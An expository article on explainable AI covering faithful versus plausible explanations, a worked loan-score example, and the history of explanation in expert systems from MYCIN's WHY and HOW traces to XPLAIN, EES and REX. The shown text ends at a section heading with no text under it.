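# Getting AI systems to explain their outputs in terms people understand

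## What counts as an explanation of a computer's output

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to explain to people why an AI system produced a given output. The problem is older than the name, and MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a component for explaining its conclusions. Explanations matter most when someone has to act on an output they cannot easily check, as a doctor, a judge or a loan applicant may have to.

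When a scoring program refuses a loan application and the applicant asks why, the reply has to be true to the computation that produced the refusal, short enough for her to follow, and useful to her. What is useful depends on whether she wants to correct a mistake in her file, apply again with a better chance, or contest the decision. Meeting all three demands in one reply is difficult, though each is easy to meet alone. A printout of the program and her data would be true, "You did not meet our criteria" is short, and general advice about paying bills on time may well be useful. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, see a central tension between making an explanation concise and making it accurate.

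### Explanation and justification

An explanation tells a person why a system produced a particular output. A justification gives reasons why the output is correct, whether or not the system used them. Suppose a bank's program refuses an applicant because of her postcode, and an employee who opens her file notices three missed payments. The missed payments may be an excellent reason to refuse her, but they are not why the program did. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, Miller (2017) likewise writes that a justification shows why a decision is good but need not describe the process behind it.

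*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) makes a matching distinction for AI systems that assert things. A "rationalising explanation" gives an argument, evidence or a proof that makes the statement rational to believe. A "process explanation" describes how the system came to believe it, and "I found it on Wikipedia" would be a minimal one. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true needs just the proof, because its validity doesn't depend on where it came from. But someone who suspects that the system discriminates, or that it will fail on the next case, needs a process explanation.

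An applicant who asks why they were refused credit could mean two things. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out that "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy" are different questions. A scoring program can predict well from factors that don't affect whether a person repays. In that case, the true answer to the first question is a poor answer to the second. US rules on credit refusals require an answer to the first. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on refusal notices, a lender that uses a scoring system must disclose the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness.

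An answer can also be understandable without explaining anything. "We cannot offer you this loan" is clear but gives no reason. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can understand a program's recommended move, even if nobody can follow the search that led to it.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of an explanation that researchers had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the system's output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a program's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she believes reflects the program's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it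 and her decision has legal consequences.

An explanation can misdescribe a model's calculation even if nobody intends it to. Engineers can train a text generator on explanations that people have written and attach it to a model that makes the predictions. The generator learns to produce text that sounds like human reasons, but this training doesn't guarantee that the text matches the model's calculation.

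An explanation that helps people make better decisions is not necessarily faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a display that supposedly highlights the words in a text that mattered most to the model. In fact, it highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking displays and distrust the others, so their decisions improve, even though every highlight is a false claim about the model. The case is contrived, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will help users, however little the explanations reflect the model's reasoning.

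Simulatability, a stricter test than a reader's impression, is how well a person who has read an explanation can predict what the system does on other inputs. It differs from plausibility in practice as well as in definition. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) found that users' ratings of explanations did not appear to predict how much those explanations helped them in such tests. Simulatability also differs from faithfulness. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), the criterion shifts attention from what happens inside the model to how useful the explanation is. A rule of thumb might predict a program's outputs very well without describing anything the program does. Weld and Bansal prefer a variant that tests whether the person can predict how a change to one input would change the output, which is closer to what an applicant who plans to reapply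 wants to know.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

There are two main ways to supply an explanation. The first is to build an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation. Under the test Lipton (2016) gives in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation that leads to the prediction in reasonable time. (He calls this property "simulatability", which is a different use of the word from the one above.) The second is to leave the model as it is and use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation, one made after the output. Martens and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that this approach uses a second complicated system to explain the first.

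Weld and Bansal describe a trade-off between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. A user can, in theory, see exactly what an interpretable model is doing, but the model may predict less well than a complex one. A post-hoc method can be used with whichever model performs best, but its explanation inherently differs from the way the system operates.

Neither label determines whether an explanation is faithful or whether people can follow it. Lipton argues that rule lists, decision trees and linear models (which add up weighted inputs) are not inherently interpretable, because with enough rules, branches or inputs they may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still has to be verified. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which a neural network gives some words in a text more weight than others.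 Some researchers took attention weights to be a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

Developers who tune post-hoc explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, optimise for explanations that are plausible but misleading. Lipton notes that people already give such explanations, as when admissions officers credited decisions to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" and those words disguised racial or gender discrimination.

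### What people expect when they ask why

Most of the definitions so far concern how an explanation relates to the machine. Miller instead surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other, and argued that AI researchers had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is.

His most important finding is that people ask contrastive questions, meaning they want to know why one thing happened rather than another. The thing that happened is the "fact", and the alternative the questioner had in mind, usually unstated, is the "foil". Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

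Contrast makes explaining harder because a program that has to guess the foil (the alternative the person has in mind) can guess wrong. But it also makes explaining less work, since the answer only has to cover the difference between the two cases. In Miller's toy example of a program that labels pictures of small animals, it is enough to explain the label "spider" rather than "beetle" by saying that the animal has eight legs and a beetle has six, without mentioning eyes or wings.

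People also expect explanations to be selective. They rarely want the complete cause of an event, and choose one or two causes from what may be an enormous number. Miller reports a case in which a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident contained over 20 events and 30 causes, and people selected only a few of them as explanations. People tend to choose abnormal causes over normal ones. For example, they explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger by its faulty seals and not by the oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both. Miller therefore argues that extracting a chain of causes and displaying it is not explaining, because it leaves the selection to the listener, and a lay listener often can't make it.

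These findings describe what people like and expect in an explanation, and people sometimes like explanations that are wrong. Weld and Bansal cite the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's result that people preferred an explanation with one clause to one with several, even when the longer one was more probable. Miller observes that if the aim is to win a user's trust, a convincing but less likely explanation may serve the explainer better than the true cause. So a developer who follows the social science closely will get explanations that people accept, but has to ensure by other means that they are true.

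### A loan score with ten parts

These demands can conflict even when nothing about the program is hidden. Suppose the score adds ten contributions, and the bank approves the loan if the total is above 0. The applicant's income contributes +4 and her years in her job +3. Eight other items, including late payments and the share of her credit limit in use, contribute −1 each.

$$4 + 3 + 8 \times (-1) = -1$$

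The program refuses her. The model is about as interpretable as a model can be, and anyone can check the sum, but it is still unclear what the letter to her should include.

The obvious short explanation names the two largest contributions, income and years in the job, both of which favoured approval. If the letter says only that these two factors mattered most, the applicant will wrongly conclude that they counted against her. If it also gives the signs, she will see that both helped her but not why she was refused. A longer list helps little. When the contributions are added in order of size, the total is +7 after two and +3 after six, and it first reaches 0, which would mean refusal, at the ninth. More generally, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show that an input with a large importance weight for a model's prediction may have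 no effect on the decision. Here, setting the income contribution to 0 lowers the total to −5, and the program still refuses her.

The complete explanation is the list of ten numbers, but according to the CFPB commentary, giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. The list is also complete only for this output. It does not show how many points another year in the job would add, so she could not use it to predict her next result.

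Other short explanations are better, but each has a drawback. The letter could group the items and state that two factors counted in her favor, by a total of 7 points, and eight counted against her, by a total of 8. That is brief and accurate, but it gives her nothing to act on.

The letter could instead state what would have had to be different for the program to approve the loan, which is a counterfactual explanation. Fernández-Loría and Provost define one as a set of inputs whose change reverses the decision, when changing only part of the set would not. Suppose a change means resetting one of the −1 items to 0. One reset brings the total to 0, which is still a refusal, and two bring it to +1, which is an approval. Any two of the eight will do, so there are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 explanations, all equally short and all true. The bank has to choose among them, and its choice can hide relevant information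 from the applicant. Martens and colleagues describe a lender that shows an applicant one true counterfactual, about her income, job tenure and loan amount, but withholds another, that the program would have approved her had she been a man.

The letter could instead compare her with other people. One method the CFPB accepts is to report the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below the average of those who only just passed. Suppose those applicants average +1 on each of income, years in the job, late payments and credit use, and −0.5 on each of the remaining six items, for a total of +1. Our applicant is 2 points behind on both late payments and credit use, but only half a point behind on each of the six, so the letter names those two. This is Miller's contrastive explanation with the foil specified ("why me, rather than someone who barely got through?"), and it is probably the best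 of the short answers. But it leaves out six items that each lowered her score by exactly as much as each of the two it names, and a different comparison group could produce different reasons.

### What a reader can check

The applicant can judge the letter's plausibility by reading it, because plausibility is just how convincing she finds it. Faithfulness depends on how well the letter matches a computation she cannot see. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. That is slightly too strong, since knowledge from outside the letter can expose a false explanation. If the letter cites her employment record and she knows that the bank never asked for one, she can tell that something is off. She still cannot confirm that an explanation is true from how sensible it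 sounds.

Testing faithfulness requires running the system. One test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, called erasure, removes the inputs that the explanation presents as most important and checks whether the output changes. If income and years in the job are removed from the ten-part score, the total drops to −8 and the result is still a refusal, so the claim that those two inputs caused it fails. The test assumes that each input contributes independently of the others, which is true of a simple sum but often false of a neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect any explanation simpler than its model to fail to match the model on some inputs, because it leaves information out. They therefore propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

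Testing simulatability also requires access to the system. A reader can predict the program's decisions on other applications from the letter alone, but she needs to see those decisions to know whether she was right.

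## Expert systems that replayed their rules, 1970s to early 1980s

A doctor who used MYCIN in the 1970s was better off than the loan applicant, because the program built its explanations from a record of its own steps.

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice by applying knowledge its builders have collected from human experts. According to *History*, a draft thesis chapter on explanation in such systems, the early expert systems INTERNIST (medical diagnosis) and MACSYMA (symbolic mathematics) had no explanation facility. DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectrometer readings, had a command called EXPLAIN, but it only printed some of the program's internal variables at the end of a run.

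### Why medicine came first

A doctor who acts on a program's advice is morally and legally responsible for what follows. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the MYCIN group's 1984 book, says that doctors must therefore understand a program's recommendation and sometimes need persuading of it. Szolovits and Pauker (1979), in *Computers and Clinical Decision Making*, thought that only interactive explanation, in which the doctor asks the program specific questions, could convince doctors.

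The essay that most influenced the MYCIN group came from MIT. In *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making*, Gorry (1973) looked back on a program that advised on acute kidney failure using decision analysis, which weighs the probability of each outcome against how good or bad it would be. The program made good decisions, but Gorry concluded that decision analysis alone could not support a program for clinicians, and he named explanation as one of the main problems to solve. He wanted a program to give the reasons for its actions in terms a physician can understand. It should identify the steps of a deduction and the facts used, so that an expert can correct them, and let the user easily find out what it contains on a given subject.

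Gorry had in mind the experts who would improve such a program. The MYCIN group also applied his criteria to doctors who would only take its advice. MYCIN had to use the same mechanism to show experts the exact step that went wrong and to help doctors with a patient judge whether the advice was sound.

### Rules that the program could translate

Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN to identify the organisms behind an infection and recommend drugs. They stored its medical judgement as if-then rules. One rule, paraphrased from *Methods for Generating Explanations* by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, is that if the organism is gram-negative (one of two groups into which a staining test sorts bacteria) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that it is Neisseria. The .8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions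 definitely hold.

The builders wrote every rule using a library of 60 basic functions and gave each function an English template with blanks. The program could then translate any rule, even a new one, into English without anyone writing the explanation by hand.

MYCIN reasoned by backward chaining, starting from a goal and working back to the facts it needed. To identify an organism, it collected the rules with conclusions about identity and tested their conditions. If a condition was still unknown, settling it became a new goal, which might have rules of its own. When the program needed a fact that only the doctor could supply, such as a laboratory result, it asked her. So apart from some opening questions about the patient, every question came from a particular rule.

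### From RULE to WHY and HOW

Shortliffe first used this to find bugs. He added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in LISP, MYCIN's programming language. At weekly meetings, members of the group saw that an English version would partly justify MYCIN's question to a doctor, and by 1973 RULE printed a translation. But it showed one rule in isolation, which fell short of what Gorry had asked for.

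Randall Davis, who joined the project soon afterwards, changed RULE into WHY and had the program keep a history tree. Each node holds a goal, along with the question the program asked or the rules it tried. The tree records whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why it failed. When testing a rule raises a new goal, that goal goes below the rule. WHY climbs the tree from the current question to the rule that needs the answer and the goal that the rule serves. Repeating WHY climbs another level. HOW goes down the tree, from a fact to whatever established it.

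### A consultation with three rules

This example simplifies a consultation that Scott and colleagues print, and the medicine is only illustrative. The program has three rules:

- The identity rule: if the culture came from a normally sterile site, such as blood, and the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae, then it is E. coli (.9).
- The family rule: if the organism is a gram-negative rod, can grow with or without oxygen, and did not infect the patient in hospital, then it belongs to Enterobacteriaceae (.8).
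- The oxygen rule: if the organism grew both in a bottle with air and in a bottle without it, then it can grow with or without oxygen (.8).

The goal is to identify the organism, so the program starts with the identity rule. The doctor reports that the culture came from blood. The organism's family is unknown, so finding it becomes a new goal, and the program turns to the family rule. The doctor reports that the organism is a gram-negative rod. The program then uses the oxygen rule to determine whether the organism needs oxygen, and she reports that it grew in both bottles. One condition of the family rule is left, so the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

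She types WHY instead of answering. The program first restates the command as a full question about why it matters where the patient caught the infection. It then prints that her answer will help determine the organism's family. It lists what it has already established (the organism is a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen) and gives the rest of the rule for identifying the family: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) for Enterobacteriaceae.

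She types WHY again, this time to ask why the family matters. The reply comes from the identity rule, one level up: the family will help identify the organism, the culture is known to come from a sterile site, and if the family is Enterobacteriaceae, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.9) for E. coli.

The line about oxygen surprises her, so she asks HOW MYCIN established it. The program replies that the oxygen rule supported that conclusion with a certainty of .8. If she had asked HOW about the staining result, it would have replied "You said so" and given the number of the question she had answered.

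She then enters that the patient caught the infection outside hospital. MYCIN treated several conditions joined by "and" as only as certain as the least certain of them, and multiplied that value by the rule's certainty factor. The family therefore gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and E. coli gets

$$0.9 \times 0.64 = 0.576$$

The doctor can follow each step. If she learns that the laboratory contaminated one of the bottles, she can see that the oxygen rule no longer applies and that the conclusion loses its support.

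MYCIN also accepted questions in ordinary English, which it matched against a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 patterns. This let it answer some of the contrastive questions that Miller describes, if the doctor named the alternative. In one printed session, a user asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. The program lists the only rule that could have concluded streptococcus and then, on request, explains that it never tried the rule, which requires a round organism, because this one was a rod. MYCIN did not keep track of the conversation, so the user had to name the organism again in every question.

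### TEIRESIAS and the experts who corrected the rules

Davis's work on WHY and HOW was the start of TEIRESIAS, his thesis program, which helped experts correct and extend MYCIN's rules. An expert who disagreed with a conclusion could follow the chain of reasoning down to the faulty rule and change it. TEIRESIAS also generated "rule models", which summarized what the rules on one subject had in common. For instance, most rules that identify the bacterium Pseudomonas aeruginosa use the site of the culture, the gram stain and the organism's shape, and the stain and the shape tend to appear together. If an expert wrote a new Pseudomonas rule that mentioned the stain but not the shape, the program could point out the omission.

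Real chains of rules could be much longer than the one above, so Davis let the user choose how much detail to see. Typing WHY 4 instead of WHY produced an answer that skipped intermediate steps, and another command, EXPLAIN, covered the same reasoning in more detail. The program measured a step's importance by its certainty factor, so that steps with a factor of 1 had no importance and less certain steps had more. *History* reports that this was seen as a "clearly imperfect" solution. A rule's certainty is a poor guide to whether the user already knows it, since a junior doctor may never have heard of a rule that has no exceptions.

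The group's first journal article, in 1973, already showed RULE printing translated rules, so *History* goes too far when it also claims that MYCIN itself had no explanation facility and that TEIRESIAS supplied one only for the people who built the rules. But MYCIN's facility did begin as a debugging aid, and a record of which rules the program applied, and in what order, is more useful to someone repairing the rules than to someone treating a patient.

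### What physicians said they wanted

For *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, first published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe sent a questionnaire to people who had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing and to 149 other doctors on the medical school's faculty or in affiliated practices. They received replies from 146 physicians, 85 in the course group and 61 in the other. In one part, the doctors rated 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do, on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They gave the highest rating to the ability to explain its advice.

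| A consultation program should … | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | +1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | +1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | +0.99 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

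These results don't show that doctors cared more about explanations than about accuracy. The two statements about errors set a standard of perfection, and a doctor who knows that her colleagues make mistakes could disagree with both and still want a program that is nearly always right. The sample was also narrow. Over half of the respondents had signed up for a course on the subject, and only 41% of the other group replied. Teach and Shortliffe write that there is no reason to expect very different results from a nationwide survey, but it seems safer to follow their earlier footnote, where they admit that they cannot generalise with certainty to physicians nationally.

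The survey also doesn't show what kind of explanation the doctors had in mind, because it asked them to rate a general statement rather than an actual explanation. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a program justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", and preferably adapt to what the user already knows. MYCIN's rule traces did not adapt. In *Explaining reasoning*, a review of explanation in such systems, Southwick (1991) complains that they give every user the same answer, whether novice or system designer.

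### The reasons missing from the rules

Clancey, who had helped build MYCIN's explanations, gave the most damaging criticism of them in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article. His standard example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8 years old. Clancey recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he had puzzled over this rule since his first months on the project in 1975. He understood every word of it but could not see why it was correct.

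The reason is that tetracycline settles in a child's developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN gave the right advice without containing this information. If a doctor asked why the program needed the patient's age, it could print the rule, which accurately explained why it had asked, but not the justification for the rule, because nobody had put one in.

A doctor must understand the reason for the rule against giving children tetracycline to know when to break it. The drug can discolour their teeth, but that is the lesser harm if an infection is likely to kill a child and tetracycline would cure it. A doctor who knows only the rule can't tell whether its reason still applies.

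Clancey learned how much justification MYCIN's rules left out when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from them. Asking experts to fill the gaps wasn't enough, because physicians often couldn't explain why a rule they followed was correct, or explained it slowly and tentatively. It was also unclear where a justification should stop, since explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already understand. Most readers accept discoloured teeth as a reason for the rule because they already understand why people dislike having black teeth.

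To try this out, he and his colleagues wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by linking each to the usual course of an infection. One rule treats alcoholism as evidence for a particular kind of meningitis. The program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also makes the patient more susceptible to infection. A doctor could learn more from this explanation than from the original rule, which gave only the association.

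A familiar, plausible explanation for a useful rule can still be false. Medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Clancey notes that biological research has discredited this account but that it still works as a memory aid.

Clancey later came to think he had been wrong to treat a justification as an objective record of why a rule is correct. People can give any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change, and he wanted justifications to record where earlier versions of the rule had failed in use.

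The strategy behind the rules was missing too. One rule connects steroid treatment with certain bacteria, and its conditions make MYCIN establish that the patient has meningitis before considering whether it is bacterial. Moving from the general to the specific is a sensible way to narrow down a diagnosis, but only the order of the conditions expressed this strategy, so MYCIN could follow it without being able to explain it. Two later systems were designed to record the missing knowledge. Clancey's NEOMYCIN represented the strategy separately from the medical rules, and William Swartout's XPLAIN kept the reasons behind the program it generated.

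### Faithful traces that missed the question

MYCIN recorded its steps as it took them and built its explanations from that record, so an explanation could not cite a rule that had played no part. This guarantee covered only what the record contained. Scott and colleagues wrote into the explanation routines their own understanding of the code that decided when to try each rule, rather than having the routines read that code. If someone had changed the code but not the routines, MYCIN could have given false accounts of why it had or had not tried a rule.

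Even an accurate trace could mislead a reader about the medicine. The rule that links alcoholism to meningitis requires that the patient be over 17. Clancey explains that the rule's author included this condition so that the program would not ask whether a child is an alcoholic. The printed rule gives it in the same form as the medical evidence, so a doctor might reasonably think that age affects how alcoholism leads to infection.

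Clancey found that the certainty factors in the causal rules generally mixed how probable a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. So a doctor who sees E. coli listed at .4 cannot tell whether the expert thought it was fairly likely, or unlikely but dangerous to miss.

Sometimes there was no medical reason for the order in which MYCIN applied its rules. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It considered alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543. A student watching the consultation might assume that a good diagnostician would use the same order and ask why, but the faithful answer would be that the rules were numbered that way.

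## Explanations composed for the user, 1983 to the late 1990s

Clancey had shown that MYCIN's rules left out the diagnostic strategy behind them and the reasons they were correct. The first attempts to fix this added the missing knowledge to the program. Later researchers worked on how to convey it to a user, and some proposed that an explanation need not retrace the program's reasoning.

### NEOMYCIN and the strategy behind a question

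Clancey and Reed Letsinger reorganised MYCIN's medical knowledge into NEOMYCIN, a program meant for teaching. *NEOMYCIN* (1981) describes the program as a psychological model of diagnosis, intended as a basis for interpreting what a student does.

NEOMYCIN stores its strategy as tasks and metarules. A task is a goal, such as completing the patient's history, and a metarule is a method for carrying out a task. The metarules don't refer to any particular disease. The program applies them to medical knowledge stored separately, which includes causal links and a taxonomy of diseases. For example, a metarule could have the program establish a general class of disease before considering its members, and the taxonomy would list bacterial meningitis as a member of the class meningitis.

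This changes the answer to WHY. Suppose the program asks whether a patient has been in hospital recently, and the user asks why. MYCIN would print the rule it was testing. In an example from Southwick, NEOMYCIN replies that it is rounding out the diagnostic information by looking into the patient's medical history. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels point out in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* that such an answer states a general principle, so a student can apply it to other patients. But it doesn't explain what a hospital stay has to do with the diagnosis. The user still needs the medical rule for that, and also the rule's justification if she doubts it.

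### XPLAIN and the digitalis adviser

William Swartout worked on justification at MIT, where a group had built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that adjusted the dose of the heart drug digitalis. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), Swartout argued that translating a program's code, or a trace of it, into English can show what the program did but not why doing it was reasonable. Programmers need the knowledge that would justify the code only while they are writing it. A programmer who knows why high blood calcium calls for less digitalis has to write only the instruction to lower the dose, not the reason for it.

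Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, was a program that wrote the advisory program and recorded why it wrote each part. The developer supplied a domain model, which contained the facts and causal relationships of the field, and a set of domain principles, which described how to do things. Each principle had a goal, a "domain rationale" that specified which facts made it applicable, and a prototype method. A module called the Writer started from the most general goal and used the principles to break it into smaller goals, until it reached steps the computer could carry out directly.

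Here is a simplified version, in which the medicine is only illustrative. The domain model contains four facts:

- Digitalis makes the heart muscle more likely to fire on its own.
- High blood calcium has the same effect.
- So does low blood potassium.
- This effect can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can kill the patient.

One domain principle has the goal of anticipating a drug's toxicity. Its rationale is that some finding in the patient contributes to the same dangerous effect as the drug. Its method is to check for that finding and lower the dose if the patient has it.

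The Writer compares the rationale with the domain model and finds two matches, calcium and potassium, so it writes a check for each. The first check lowers the dose if calcium is high and, like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, includes no reason. But the Writer's record links the check to the principle and to the facts that matched it. If a doctor asks why the program lowered the dose, the program can explain that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more likely to fire on its own, which can lead to fibrillation, so it lowered the dose in anticipation of toxicity.

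MYCIN's builders could have typed a sentence about discoloured teeth next to the tetracycline rule, but nothing would have kept the sentence accurate when someone changed the rule. In XPLAIN, the justification is the set of facts the Writer used to derive the code, so it explains why the code is there. If the developer adds another finding to the model and runs the Writer again, the new check has its own justification.

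The guarantee doesn't cover the facts themselves. The model in this example contains no explanation of why calcium affects the heart, and if that fact were false, the Writer would produce a faulty check and a convincing justification for it.

XPLAIN could also leave out conditions that programmers add because the computer needs them, such as the age limit in MYCIN's rule about alcoholism. The developer could attach a viewpoint to a step, stating which kind of user should see it, and XPLAIN omitted that step from explanations for everyone else. Even so, Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, judged that XPLAIN's explanations were excellent but that their information seemed best suited to the engineers who build such systems.

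### Planning an answer and the next one

An explanation can contain the right facts and still fail because the user doesn't understand it. Johanna Moore analysed conversations between advisers and people seeking advice, and found that those people often did not understand the first explanation and asked a follow-up question. MYCIN, however, treated every question separately. Its two commands, HOW and WHY, were also narrow. Southwick reports that they covered at most three of the 13 types of question in a list one researcher adapted for expert systems. For instance, a user could not ask which of two options was better.

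Moore worked with Swartout and Cécile Paris on the Explainable Expert Systems project (EES), a framework for building expert systems that could explain themselves. Its text planner worked out what to say from the effect the explanation should have on the user. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) illustrates this with the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggested improvements to Common Lisp programs. SETQ and SETF are Lisp commands that store a value. The advisor recommends replacing one with the other, and its goal is for the user to make the change.

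1. The planner chooses a strategy for that goal, which is to recommend the change and then persuade the user to make it.
2. To persuade her, it connects the change to a goal that she is assumed to share, making her program easier to maintain.
3. It then contrasts the two commands. The system knows many differences between them, but only one matters for maintenance: SETQ can store a value only in a simple variable, while SETF can store one in any "generalized variable".
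4. The planner keeps a user model, a record of what this user knows, and "generalized variable" is not in it. It therefore adds a definition: a storage location that any access function can name.

The resulting four-sentence answer recommends SETF, states the difference and defines the term. Step 3 is the kind of selection that Miller found people expect.

The planner also saves the plan behind the text, including what each part was for, what it assumed the user knew, and which other strategies it could have used. After a reply such as "Huh?", it can use this record to look for an assumption that may have been wrong, or to try a strategy it passed over, such as an analogy with something the user already knows. In *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, Moore and Swartout (1989) give examples of their system working out what an ambiguous follow-up question refers to and elaborating on an explanation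 the user misunderstood.

Every sentence in the SETF answer comes from the knowledge the advisor uses to make recommendations, but the planner selects those sentences because they should persuade the user. If SETF had a drawback, a strategy that mentions only differences in its favour would mislead the user without stating anything false. Martens and colleagues' lender did much the same when it showed an applicant one true counterfactual and withheld another.

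User models had their own problems. Some systems inferred what a user knew from her responses. Southwick notes that such a system may suddenly change its behaviour without the user seeing why. With practice, she may learn to give the responses that produce the behaviour she wants, and the model then no longer describes her.

Critiquing systems got some of the same information by having the user propose a solution first. In a 1983 version of ONCOCIN, a cancer therapy program descended from MYCIN, the doctor entered the treatment she planned. The program worked out its own recommendation, found the most general level at which the two plans differed, and explained the significant differences. Her plan was the foil, in Miller's terms, so the program did not have to infer it.

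### A second process that builds the explanation

EES composed its answers from the knowledge that the expert system itself used. Michael Wick and William Thompson dropped that restriction in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992). They objected that existing explanations were little more than traces of detailed steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. They proposed "reconstructive" explanation, in which a separate process works out how to explain the conclusion. The steps the user reads, called the line of explanation, may differ from the steps the expert system took, called the line of reasoning.

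Their prototype was called REX. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked, and an example from car repair shows the consequences. Suppose an expert system has a rule, taken from a garage's records, that a spluttering engine in a car driven 20,000 miles since its last service probably means a clogged fuel filter. While testing for other faults, the system has found that the tank is full and the spark plugs work. It applies the rule and concludes that the filter is clogged.

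A set of constraints filters the facts that the expert system used or inferred, and REX receives the remaining ones as "reasoning cues". In this example, the cues are that the engine splutters, the tank is full and the plugs work. REX also has its own high-level description of the field, which consists of possible moves from one hypothesis to the next and the cues each move requires. One move goes from no hypothesis to "the engine is short of fuel" if the engine splutters and the plugs work. Another goes from that hypothesis to "the filter is clogged" if the tank is full.

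The explainer searches backwards from the expert system's conclusion to the empty hypothesis. A "story teller" module then orders the steps from data to conclusion and arranges each as a small story with a setting, theme, plot and resolution. Another module fills in a text template. For example, a car owner reads that a spluttering engine with good spark plugs is short of fuel, and that since the tank is full, a clogged filter must be restricting the flow.

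This explanation is much clearer than a rule about mileage, and it gives the owner the reason a clogged filter would produce these symptoms, which the expert system's rule did not contain. According to Wick, developers of an expert system can worry less about whether users will understand its strategy, because REX can substitute a simpler one in the explanation.

But the explanation leaves out the mileage, on which the conclusion depended. If someone had typed 20,000 miles instead of 2,000, the owner could check every fact in the explanation, find them all correct, and miss the error. A rule trace would have shown her the wrong mileage. REX does start from facts in the expert system's run and end at the system's conclusion, but in Wick's description it reconstructs "plausible connections" between them.

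Wick defends this by saying that human experts do the same. Citing research by Ericsson and Simon, he says experts often can't recall the details of how they solved a problem. When asked to explain, they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as material from textbooks. He suggests this freedom may be part of the reason human explanations are so good.

The comparison with human experts shows that reconstruction is normal, but it doesn't show that it is safe. Lipton's admissions officers were also reconstructing when they credited their decisions to "leadership". Human experts reconstruct because they have no complete record of their reasoning, whereas an expert system can keep one. A reconstruction is reasonable for a car owner who wants to understand the fault, as long as she knows it is a justification and can also ask for the trace, but someone checking whether the system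 works properly needs the trace.

Wick's better argument was that a second line of reasoning can test the first. Trying to independently justify a rule that an expert system has learned from experience may reveal exceptions that the learning process missed. He also suggested that a system could assign more confidence to a hypothesis that several methods support. This works only if the second process can fail. REX is given a conclusion and looks for a route to it, so finding one is fairly weak evidence that the conclusion is right, though finding none would be a useful warning.

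Researchers gradually moved towards Wick's view. He recalls heated workshop discussions in 1988 and 1990 about whether explanation was a primary task for an expert system, equal to solving the problem. At the 1993 workshop most participants agreed that it was, and he considers the growing acceptance of reconstructive techniques one of that meeting's most significant trends.

### Requirements that conflict

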